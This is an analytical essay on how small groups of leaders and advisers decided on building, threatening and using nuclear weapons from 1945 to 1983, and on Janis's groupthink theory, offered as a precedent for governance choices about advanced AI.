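# Small-group crisis decision-making in nuclear confrontations as a precedent for AI choices

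## The question and the cases

Historians, political scientists and psychologists study how a leader and a few advisers, usually meeting in secret, decided during nuclear confrontations whether to build nuclear weapons, threaten to use them or actually use them. Some of those decisions could have killed hundreds of millions of people, few of whom knew at the time what the options were. Most of the record comes from the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to 1991. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to write about these decisions too, because choices about the most capable AI systems also rest with few people.

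The decision group is the people who take part in a decision, usually a leader and fewer than about twenty advisers. Political culture here means the attitudes and norms about politics that a public or a governing class widely shares. If a decision group makes the decisive choice, does the country's political culture matter, or only who is in the group?

A small group's decision in a crisis may depend on its members' temperaments and rivalries, but also on the culture they come from. When six ministers decide in secret, the opinions of fifty million other people have no obvious way to affect the choice. Culture may still have influenced who reached high office, which options they would be ashamed to propose, and what they expect to happen if they look weak. If only temperaments and rivalries matter, swapping one or two members should often change the choice. If culture matters most, replacements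 from the same governing class should choose much alike, and a bigger group should reach the same answer as a smaller one.

Britain offers a rough test of whether culture or the group making the decision matters more. During the Second World War, Winston Churchill treated the bomb as the prime minister's business alone and, according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, declined to consult even the ministers who ran the army, navy and air force. He gave Britain's consent to the atomic bombing of Japan on 1 July 1945. His successor, Clement Attlee, decided with five colleagues in 1947 to develop a British bomb. In July 1954 Churchill, prime minister again, put the hydrogen bomb to his full Cabinet. Some ministers complained that they had not been consulted, and the Cabinet argued over morality and cost before agreeing on 26 July. Approval from one man, a group of six and a full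 Cabinet suggests that culture mattered more than the group. The evidence is weak, however, because Churchill's Defence Policy Committee had already authorised the hydrogen bomb programme on 16 June, according to the British Academy's chronology, so the Cabinet was debating something a smaller group had settled.

### Weapons and deterrence

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and was the only country with such bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Britain followed on 3 October 1952, France on 13 February 1960 and China on 16 October 1964. These first bombs drew their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb (called "the Super" in 1950) uses a fission explosion to fuse hydrogen, and its power has no practical upper limit. The first American device, tested on 1 November 1952, released as much energy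 as 10 million tons of TNT, compared with about 13,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a true one in 1955.

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from attacking by convincing it that the harm from retaliation would outweigh any gain. Within a month of Hiroshima, on 28 August 1945, Attlee told ministers that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was "an atomic bomb on another great city". For the threat to work, enough weapons must survive a first strike, and the opponent must believe that somebody would give the order to fire them. During the 1960s both superpowers acquired forces that could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Neither could then gain from an all-out war, but either could still hope to gain in a crisis by seeming more willing to risk one.

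Strategic nuclear weapons are meant for long-range strikes on an enemy's homeland, against its cities, industry or nuclear forces. The United States has kept a "triad" of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers since the early 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Tactical weapons have shorter ranges and are meant for use on or near a battlefield, against troops, ships or airfields. Many have smaller yields, but they are defined by their purpose, and some are more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. The distinction affects who decides to use the weapons, because tactical weapons are kept with units in the field, where a commander under attack may have both the means and a motive to fire them long before his government has decided.

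### Presidential sole authority

In the United States only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. He can ask for advice, but according to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs Congress, he needs no agreement from his generals or from Congress, and neither can overrule him. He may order a first strike as well as a retaliatory one. If warning systems detect an attack, he joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and senior officers, picks from prepared war plans, identifies himself with a code from a card he carries, and sends the order. Officers must refuse an unlawful command, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

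The rule that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on their use. Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, had little part in ordering the atomic bombings; the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the directive. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces sole authority to 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. That day General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, reported that a third bomb would be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memo that it was not to be dropped on Japan "without express authority from the President." In 1948, with the Soviet Union blockading Berlin, the military asked for custody of the bombs. Truman refused because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use one. That September the National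 Security Council, the president's foreign policy cabinet, adopted NSC-30, which left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, to be made when he judged that a decision was needed.

Today people defend the same rule on the opposite ground, that it lets the United States fire quickly. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes and submarine missiles in half that time, which by some estimates leaves a president under ten minutes to decide. Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that deterrence depends on the expectation that the military would retaliate as soon as the president gives a legal order. The argument has some force for a surprise attack, but it does not explain why the groups were small in 1945, 1947 or 1950, when nobody faced a deadline of minutes, or why Kennedy kept the circle tight in October 1962, when he had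 days. Secrecy explains those cases better. Kennedy saw no logical reason for the president to hold the power. That December he told Denmark's foreign minister that "History had given him" the power.

"Sole" also needs qualifying, because some presidents authorized commanders in advance to fire in defined emergencies. But allies had no veto after the war. Truman and his successors promised to consult them only as far as time and circumstances allowed.

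Presidents with sole authority still consult others. Kos and Gibbons (2025) trace the origins and consequences of this power in *A Sobering Duty*. They found that presidents were generally horrified when they saw the existing plans for nuclear war, and that they consulted their advisers but did not always take the advice. A group of thirteen may therefore have only one member whose vote counts. The public has had even less influence over the rule. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans said that sole authority made them somewhat or very uncomfortable, yet the rule stands. This counts against culture as an explanation, but only a little, because a peacetime survey doesn't show what a president fears from voters during a crisis.

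### The episodes

Seven episodes supply most of the evidence.

| Date | Decision group | Choice faced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 1945 | About four: Stimson, Marshall and Groves, with Truman letting the plan run | Whether and how to use the first atomic bombs against Japan | US aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Truman then halted further atomic attacks |
| 8 January 1947 | Six: Attlee and five ministers | Whether Britain should develop its own atomic bomb | The ministers approved the work in secret; Britain tested a bomb in 1952 |
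| 31 January 1950 | Four: Truman and a committee of three | Whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb after the first Soviet atomic test | Truman ordered the work to go on; the United States tested a device in 1952 |
| October 1962 | Thirteen: Kennedy and the twelve full members of ExComm, with other advisers often present | How to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba | Kennedy blockaded Cuba and struck a bargain; the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles |
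| October 1969 | Two at the core: President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger | Whether to raise nuclear readiness secretly, so that Moscow would press North Vietnam to settle | The alert ran for most of the month and won no visible concession |
| 24–25 October 1973 | Six or seven officials, without the president | How to answer a Soviet hint of sending troops into the Arab–Israeli war | The officials put US forces on alert worldwide; no Soviet troops went in |
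| 26 September 1983 | One: Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer | Whether to report a satellite alarm of incoming US missiles as real | Petrov reported a false alarm, correctly |

ExComm was the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, Kennedy's advisory group in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The group sizes are less certain than they look, because they depend on who is counted as a member. The 1950 decision on the hydrogen bomb is an example. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of the American bomb programme, had asked its scientific advisers about the weapon, and in October 1949 they told it that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment. Truman then turned to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. Acheson and Johnson were in favour. Lilienthal sided with the scientists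 at first, but by the last meeting, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014), he had concluded that nobody could stop the project, and he accepted Acheson's draft. Four people is a fair count of those who settled the matter, but there was also pressure from outside the group. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs* reproduces a submission in which the Commission warned Truman that Congress's atomic energy committee was preparing to act on the question and that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project".

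The dates are also imprecise. Histories often give 31 January 1950 as the day Truman decided to build the hydrogen bomb. In his letter to Lilienthal that day, which the archive summarises under the title *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), Truman asked the Commission only to find out whether such a weapon was technically feasible. The Commission and the Defense Department would jointly set the scale and pace of that work. Truman approved all-out development on 10 March, at the request of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. What looks like one decision made at a single meeting may have been two or three smaller decisions, each harder to refuse than the one before.

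Five of the seven groups are American. Scholars know these best because Kennedy taped his meetings and Washington has released many papers. But a question about political culture requires comparing cultures, and there is little evidence from outside the United States. The sample also has survivorship bias, since all seven cases come from a world that avoided nuclear war after 1945.

### When an individual mattered

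An individual mattered to a decision if another plausible holder of the same post, with the same information, would probably have chosen otherwise. This test is narrower and easier to apply than the loose claim that Kennedy or Petrov "saved the world". A plausible holder is someone who could really have been in the post, such as the vice president, the defeated candidate or the next officer on the rota, and not a hypothetical saint or madman.

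Truman's decisions in 1945 show how the test works. In the first full briefing Truman received, Groves wrote that the bomb should be decisive in ending the war and that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan." Groves later described Truman's role as "noninterference". Truman could have stopped the bombings and bears responsibility for letting them happen, but it is hard to name a plausible president that summer who would have stopped them, so by the test he probably did not matter. His decision to halt the bombings on 10 August is harder to judge. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, which sounds like a personal motive. But Japan had offered to surrender early that day, and a less compassionate president might also have paused.

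The test can be applied to advisers and to people who were absent. The two economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, were not at Attlee's meeting in January 1947, and the UK government's *What's the Context?* (2022) calls it "no coincidence" that the ministers who controlled spending were missing. Their presence probably would not have changed the result, because they had argued in October 1946 that Britain could not afford a uranium plant for the bomb and had lost to the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin. But that defeat over a plant does not prove that they would have lost again over the weapon.

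The definition has two weaknesses. First, it holds information fixed, although choosing who will inform him is one of the main things a leader does. Where that choice seems important, it has to be tested as a separate decision. Second, "probably" sets a high bar. Suppose a different president would have raised the chance of nuclear war from 5% to 20%. Both presidents would probably have avoided war, but a difference of 15 percentage points is enormous when hundreds of millions of lives depend on it. Changes in the odds should therefore be recorded even when the outcome would probably have been the same.

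### The choices about AI

People apply the nuclear precedent to five choices about advanced AI. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) decides whether to train a stronger system and whether to release it. The developer or a government may pause training or release. Someone may hand control to AI systems by letting them act or decide with little human checking. A government may act against a rival's project, for instance by cutting off its supply of computer chips or sabotaging its data centres.

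In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works by academics and policy researchers who draw on nuclear history for AI. In one of these, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening the infrastructure needed to achieve it. In *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, took the handling of the Cuban missile crisis as evidence against elites managing the creation of human-level AI well, but called this a guess from a shallow investigation.

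The seven episodes match the five choices unevenly. In 1947 and 1950 governments decided whether to develop a weapon, which is closest to the choice to train. Truman's halt to atomic bombing in August 1945 was a pause. Kennedy acted against a rival's deployment in 1962. Petrov was the human check between an automatic alarm and his superiors, the kind of check people give up when they hand over control. Release has no counterpart, since no government ever made nuclear weapons available to the general public.

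## How a few people came to decide on the first nuclear weapons

In 1945 the few Americans who knew about the atomic bomb argued about where, when and how to use it, but apparently never about whether to use it. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, found no evidence that any senior American official considered that question. *The Interim Committee* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) lists six options that planners had that spring, all of which involved exploding a bomb, from a demonstration in front of observers to an attack on a city without warning.

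Until May 1945, Malloy writes, almost the only people who had discussed targets were far below the president. They were scientists and engineers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and a handful of lower-ranking air force officers. By December 1944, William Parsons, who ran the laboratory's ordnance division, thought the only question left was which Japanese city to bomb first. Many of his colleagues did not know that Japan was the target. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, told the nuclear policy researcher Arjun Makhijani that he had expected the bomb to be used on Germany until the Germans surrendered. Physicists who had joined the project to build the bomb before Hitler did could hardly object to a plan to use it on Japan if they did not know the plan existed.

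### The Interim Committee

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in early May 1945, with Truman's approval, to advise until a permanent body existed. He chaired it, with his assistant George Harrison as deputy. The other members were Ralph Bard from the Navy Department, William Clayton from the State Department, James Byrnes, and three leaders of wartime science, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton. Byrnes represented Truman and soon became secretary of state. Four physicists, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, formed a scientific panel. Marshall and Groves attended several meetings but were not members.

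According to the museum, the committee's official task was to report on wartime controls, publicity, and post-war research and legislation. The US Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* adds the proper use of the weapon in war to these tasks. Groves later said the purpose was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show that men in uniform had not decided alone. He had reasons to understate the civilians' role, but the committee does seem to have spent little time on alternatives.

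The Interim Committee met on 31 May 1945 from ten in the morning until a quarter past four, with an hour for lunch. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of documents with commentary, lists the subjects discussed, including secrecy, whether to inform the Soviet Union, the bomb's effect on Japan, and the problem of "undesirable scientists." Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade the Japanese to surrender. He later recalled that the group discussed the idea for about ten minutes over lunch. Others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would lose the shock of surprise. The members agreed that the best target was a vital war plant that employed many workers and was closely surrounded by their houses. The historian Barton Bernstein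 reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the committee could name a factory as the target while accepting that the bomb would kill families living nearby.

On 1 June the committee met executives from DuPont, Westinghouse and two other contractors, who confirmed its belief that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in production facilities. It then agreed to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson took this advice to Truman on 6 June. On 21 June the committee reaffirmed it, and also recommended scrapping the clause in the Quebec agreement under which Britain and the United States each needed the other's consent to use the bomb. Churchill gave Britain's consent ten days later.

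### Surrender terms and the people who could not be told

Secrecy also kept officials from weighing the bomb against the obvious alternative of offering Japan better terms. On 28 May Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Tokyo, urged Truman to promise that Japan could keep its emperor. Truman said he had been thinking along the same lines and sent Grew to clear the idea with Stimson, Marshall and the navy secretary, James Forrestal. They met in Stimson's office the next day. Stimson favoured softer terms but said the time was wrong, Marshall agreed, and the meeting ended without a decision.

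After the war, Stimson attributed the delay to the fighting on Okinawa, which might have made a concession look like weakness. Malloy doubts this, because nobody who wrote about the meeting at the time mentioned Okinawa. Stimson wrote in his diary that it was "an awkward meeting" because he could not discuss the bomb in front of some of those present, and he thought the bomb would govern the whole situation. Grew recorded only that the delay was for "certain military reasons, not divulged". Stimson and Marshall then sent the others away and talked about the bomb, while Stimson's deputy John McCloy took notes. Stimson assumed that he could return to the surrender terms later. By the time he tried, at the Potsdam conference in July, Byrnes opposed the promise about the emperor, and it was dropped from the Allies' ultimatum.

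Historians disagree about whether softer surrender terms could have ended the war without the bomb. Gar Alperovitz argues that they would have been enough when combined with a Soviet declaration of war. Herbert Bix thinks that Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even with a clear promise about the emperor. Telegrams that American codebreakers read in July support Bix. In them, Japan's ambassador in Moscow advised Tokyo to accept unconditional surrender if the imperial house survived, and the foreign minister refused. An offer in May might well have failed too. But Truman had been receptive to making one, and he never heard people who knew about both the surrender terms and the bomb debate them together.

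### The scientists who objected

Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, told its scientists on 2 June what the committee had concluded. Some of them decided to write a second opinion. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, chaired the group, and Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote much of its report. The group argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race and wreck the chance of international control, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

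Compton sent the Franck Report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering note in which he raised doubts about it. The scientific panel answered on 16 June that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." The four physicists added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan." Stimson's committee had therefore asked them whether anything other than an attack would bring surrender, but had not given them the information they needed to judge. It relied on their answer when it met on 21 June. Harrison summarised Franck's arguments for Stimson on 26 June, five days after that meeting.

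Bard, who had sat on the committee throughout, changed his mind. On 27 June he proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning so that the United States could keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation." Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard proposed this to Truman in person, but Burr notes that Bard later denied doing so and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

On 17 July Szilard completed a petition to Truman with about 68 signatures from project scientists. They did not rule out using the bomb, but they asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms first and warned him about an arms race. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and Groves, who had him under surveillance, held it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's office. Truman was in Europe and never saw it. Irving Janis's idea of groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress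 their doubts, explains little of this, since most of the doubters never belonged to the group making the decision.

### Kyoto and what Truman understood

Groves's Target Committee of officers and scientists met on 10 and 11 May, in Oppenheimer's office according to the Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings*. They wanted an urban area more than three miles across that the air force would probably not bomb before August. Groves wanted undamaged cities so that he could measure the bomb's effects. The committee ranked Kyoto and Hiroshima highest. It saw an advantage in Kyoto being an intellectual centre, because it thought the people there would be better able to appreciate the weapon's significance.

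Stimson told Groves, "I don't want Kyoto bombed." He cared about the city's history as the old capital, but when he raised the matter with Truman on 24 July, he stressed that destroying it might embitter the Japanese so much that they would side with the Soviet Union after the war. Truman agreed emphatically and wrote in his diary the next day that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and "not women and children."

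The historian Alex Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, takes Truman's diary literally. In Ross's (2026) summary, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima to save Kyoto, and Truman came away believing he had chosen a military base over a city. On this account, Truman was not lying when he told the public that Hiroshima was a military base. According to the Publishers Weekly review, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Stimson's notes of his briefings never show him telling Truman that civilians would die. The review adds that a sample announcement given to Truman named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base".

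Truman's first full briefing prepared him poorly to spot the error. On 25 April, Groves and Stimson took him through a 23-page report in no more than 45 minutes. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Wellerstein, who published the documents alongside *The Most Awful Responsibility*, warns that Groves is an unreliable witness, but the evidence for the length of the report and the meeting does not depend on Groves's memory.

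Other historians, including Bernstein and Richard Frank, allow that Truman may have deceived himself. A conversation on 6 June gives some support to that reading. Stimson told Truman that he had doubts about bombing cities and killing civilians, and also that he worried about finding targets for the atomic bomb. If Truman had connected the two, he would have seen that the bomb required an undamaged city. He could also have asked. Wellerstein makes a good case that Truman did neither, but because one question would have corrected his ignorance, it excuses him less than if others had kept the truth from him.

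### The order to stop

The directive of 25 July, which Stimson approved and General Thomas Handy signed, named four possible targets and told the air force to drop additional bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff." Truman signed no order himself. Because the directive already covered additional bombs, the bombing of Nagasaki needed no further decision in Washington after Hiroshima. Bernstein and Martin Sherwin argue that tighter control from the top could have prevented the second bombing.

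Truman may not have known that the attack on Nagasaki was coming. On 24 July, Stimson showed him a schedule that listed a bomb "of tested type" for around 6 August and a second for around 24 August. The schedule covered only the plutonium design tested at Trinity, the first atomic test. A uranium bomb, whose design was untested, would be ready at nearly the same time as the first plutonium bomb. Someone who missed the words "of tested type" would have expected more than two weeks between attacks, but they came three days apart. Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, concludes that Truman learned on 8 August that Hiroshima was a city, when the Nagasaki attack was already under way, and that his order of 10 August was his first truly informed major decision about the bomb.

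We know the reasons Truman gave the cabinet that day from the diary of the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, who also noted that Truman disliked killing "all those kids." Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, although at the time he was doing all he could to hurry the next bomb. Truman was still weighing a third atomic attack hours before the Japanese surrender notice reached him, according to the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017). The order of 10 August took the decision away from Groves and the air force, but it is uncertain what Truman would have decided if Japan had fought on.

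### Whether the test could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, a much smaller group considered a risk to everyone on Earth. At a meeting of theorists Oppenheimer had called in Berkeley, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a patch of air produced energy this way faster than it lost energy, it would heat the air next to it, and the reaction would spread around the world.

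Let *G* be the rate at which fusion heats the patch and *L* the rate at which the patch loses energy, chiefly because its hot electrons give off radiation that escapes. The reaction can spread only if *G* exceeds *L*, so the ratio *L/G* is a safety factor, and the reaction dies out if it is above 1. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation at Los Alamos in August 1946. They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio fell to about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees, which no bomb then under consideration could produce in a large enough volume of air. They also wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work highly desirable.

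That report came a year after the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. In 1942 Hans Bethe had checked Teller's first estimate and quickly found unjustified assumptions in it, and more work followed at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had meanwhile travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton about the estimate. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, reported that he would have stopped the work if the odds of disaster had been worse than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had been any such probability and said that the calculation had shown ignition to be impossible.

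The theorists, Compton and Groves knew of the possibility that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Robert Serber, who was at Berkeley, recalled that the question got into a document that went to Washington, where officials kept noticing it and sending it back down. There is no known record of anyone raising it with Truman. Oppenheimer, Compton and Groves accepted the risk in practice by carrying on, but nobody formally accepted it on behalf of the public. Shortly before the test, Fermi annoyed Groves by offering to take bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. When the flash came, Conant, watching from the base camp, thought for an instant that it had. It is also unclear whether a president approved the test. Anders (1988), in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, found the evidence from Groves and his subordinate Kenneth Nichols inconclusive and raised the possibility that the test went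 ahead without any presidential action.

The physicists were right about ignition, but their confidence was not always a safe guide. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares the ignition calculation with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, whose designers expected 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. The ignition result was more reliable because the calculation assumed more reactivity than anyone expected. But it still depended on the theorists having thought of every reaction that mattered, which the Castle Bravo designers had failed to do.

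### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Americans had been thinking about a hydrogen bomb for seven years and still had no workable design. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, whether to develop the weapon. Eight of the nine members, including Conant and Fermi, met at the end of October, and this time they were free to recommend against it.

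All eight advisers opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought it had a better than even chance of success within five years. They disagreed about how firmly to renounce the bomb, so they attached two annexes to their report. Conant, Oppenheimer and four others wrote that the United States should never build it, because its unlimited power could make it a weapon of genocide. They hoped the country would limit war by example. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought existing methods could detect a test, so other countries would know if anyone broke the pledge.

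The commission split as well. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed going ahead, while Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean were in favour. Senator Edwin Johnson had already mentioned the secret project on television on 1 November. On 18 November Truman gave the question to Acheson, Louis Johnson and Lilienthal.

Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal met together only twice. Johnson and Lilienthal quarreled at the first meeting, on 22 December, and Acheson afterwards dealt with each of them separately. Acheson could not see how the United States could persuade a hostile power to disarm by setting an example. In January Johnson bypassed his two colleagues and sent Truman a Joint Chiefs paper arguing for the weapon. Truman told an aide that the paper made a lot of sense.

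On 31 January the three agreed on a recommendation and walked over to the White House, where they met Truman for about seven minutes. Lilienthal had accepted the draft, but he began to explain his remaining misgivings. Truman cut him short and asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When they said yes, Truman replied that the United States had no choice. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that objecting had been like saying no to a steamroller.

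### Six ministers in London

Attlee handled atomic matters through numbered ad hoc committees of ministers. At one of them, GEN 75, Dalton and Cripps had opposed the uranium plant and lost. For the weapon itself, Attlee convened a new committee, GEN 163, without them. Its other members were Ernest Bevin, Herbert Morrison, Lord Addison, A. V. Alexander and John Wilmot.

GEN 163 met once, on 8 January 1947. Lord Portal, who ran the atomic production programme, gave the ministers three options: no bomb, a bomb developed through the usual departments, or a bomb developed under special arrangements for secrecy. He recommended the last. Bevin argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly, and the ministers took Portal's advice. Attlee later said that some members of his Cabinet "were not fit to be trusted with secrets of this kind." Parliament learned of the work in May 1948, from a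 brief answer to a question.

Truman put his chief dissenter, Lilienthal, on the committee of three, where he lost the argument. The British group was larger but heard less opposition because it didn't include Attlee's critics, so a group's size is a poor measure of how much its members argue. Attlee's ministers did formally have the option of having no bomb, which the Interim Committee had lacked in 1945.

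### Choice or momentum

Wellerstein, quoted in Horgan's *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will* (2026), sees the atomic bombings as the result of "an accumulation of smaller decisions" and a near-universal assumption that the weapons would be used. Groves's biographer Robert Norris similarly argues that Truman decided not to override existing plans. Alperovitz and Sherwin hold that Truman made a real decision, because he chose between forms of diplomacy and warfare.

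The two sides partly mean different things by a decision. If it means that somebody with authority considered an alternative and could have taken it, then using the bomb at all in 1945 hardly qualifies, because nobody with authority considered an alternative. Sparing Kyoto does qualify, because a determined secretary of war took it off the target list against the advice of the general in charge, and another might easily have left it on. The halt on 10 August also qualifies. The programme was already moving towards use, but individuals could still choose which city to bomb and when to launch a third attack.

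Britain had begun moving towards a bomb well before GEN 163 met. At the end of 1945 the government approved a reactor to make plutonium, and in August 1946 the air staff formally asked for an atomic bomb. To refuse the bomb in January 1947, ministers would have had to stop work already under way in several departments, and Attlee had excluded the ministers most likely to refuse.

The hydrogen bomb is the hardest case to explain by momentum alone, because eight advisers and three of five commissioners had put an alternative in writing. McGeorge Bundy, later Kennedy's national security adviser, argued that the government missed a real chance by never properly exploring an agreement not to test. Whether the chance was real depends on how Stalin would have responded. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Moscow would have seen American restraint as a trick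 or a weakness and gone ahead. The American weapons designer Herbert York answered that kind of worry by arguing that waiting would have carried little risk, since the United States had plenty of fission bombs and could have caught up after a Soviet test.

York's argument seems stronger on the narrow question of whether Truman could safely have waited, and it holds even if Sakharov was right about Stalin. But Truman, according to Horgan, told a colleague that he did not find it easy to order a weapon that would kill ten million people, but he expected the Soviets to build one and wanted the United States to build one first. His letter of 31 January asked only for a feasibility study, which left him free to stop. He also announced that day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, so when the Joint Chiefs asked for all-out development a few weeks later, he would have had to reverse himself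 publicly to refuse.

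## Groupthink and how it has been tested

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, wanted to explain why people inside a decision group keep quiet about their doubts or talk themselves out of them. This failure is different from keeping people out of the group. Most of the scientists who objected to bombing Japan never reached the committee that recommended it, and Attlee kept his two economic ministers out of the meeting on the British bomb. *Groupthink*, an early draft of Janis's theory, starts from a question Kennedy asked after the Bay of Pigs: "How could we have been so stupid?"

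### The Bay of Pigs

On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained and armed by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's southern coast, to begin the overthrow of Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured most of them. Kennedy had been president for three months. According to the Kennedy School of Government's *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, the first plan against Castro emerged at a CIA meeting on 18 January 1960, a year before Kennedy took office. Like Truman in 1945, he had to decide whether to stop an operation that was already under way.

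Kennedy's advisers on the Bay of Pigs invasion included Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and Bundy, the national security adviser. Janis thought stupidity could hardly explain such a group's mistake. The advisers accepted three false assumptions: that a surprise raid by obsolete B-26 bombers would destroy Castro's air force, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army, and that he could not put down uprisings in support of the brigade. Janis conceded that faulty intelligence deserved much of the blame, but found that no adviser had questioned the CIA's planners about any of these assumptions.

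Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected strongly in a memorandum to Kennedy and Rusk, but asked only a few timid questions at the meetings. He later wrote that the circumstances of the discussion had undone his impulse to speak up. Janis drew up a list of eight symptoms of groupthink from this case and others, including the failure to prepare for Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the escalation of the Vietnam War under President Lyndon Johnson.

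| Symptom | What members do | An example from Janis |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Discount obvious dangers and take extreme risks | Kennedy's advisers still believed they could hide the American role after news of the plan had begun to leak |
| Rationalisation | Explain away warnings | In 1964 some officials expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to talks, and another four weeks if six did not work |
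| Belief in the group's morality | Ignore ethical consequences | Senator William Fulbright spoke against the invasion at Kennedy's invitation, and Kennedy moved on without asking for reactions |
| Stereotypes of the enemy | Think opponents too evil to negotiate with, or too weak or stupid to resist | The advisers thought Castro's forces feeble |
| Pressure on doubters | Challenge anyone who questions the plan | Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt as soon as somebody raised it |
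| Self-censorship | Keep misgivings to themselves | Schlesinger confined his objections to paper |
| Illusion of unanimity | Take silence for agreement | Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara had widely differing assumptions about the plan |
| Mindguards | Shield the leader and the group from unwelcome information | Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, told Schlesinger not to push his opposition any further |

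### The causal chain

The symptoms stand in the middle of a chain of causes:

*antecedent conditions → a drive for agreement → the eight symptoms → defects in deliberation → a poor decision*

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, lists four antecedents of groupthink from Janis's 1972 book: cohesion (how strongly members are attached to the group), insulation from outside information and criticism, a leader who promotes his own preference, and the lack of a methodical procedure for weighing options. Janis later added similar views among the members, high stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem, which a recent failure can cause. He thought cohesion mattered most. He argued that people who share responsibility for a frightening decision keep up one another's confidence and calm, and that disagreement threatens both.

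A group in this state considers few options, often only two, and does not think hard about its objectives. It neglects the risks of the plan it prefers and never reconsiders the plans it rejected. It seeks little expert information, attends mainly to facts that suit it, and prepares no fallback. These seven defects are the usual measure of process quality, which is how thoroughly a group surveys options, risks and information, whatever the outcome. The last arrow in the chain therefore means only that the defects make a good outcome less likely, since luck also affects results.

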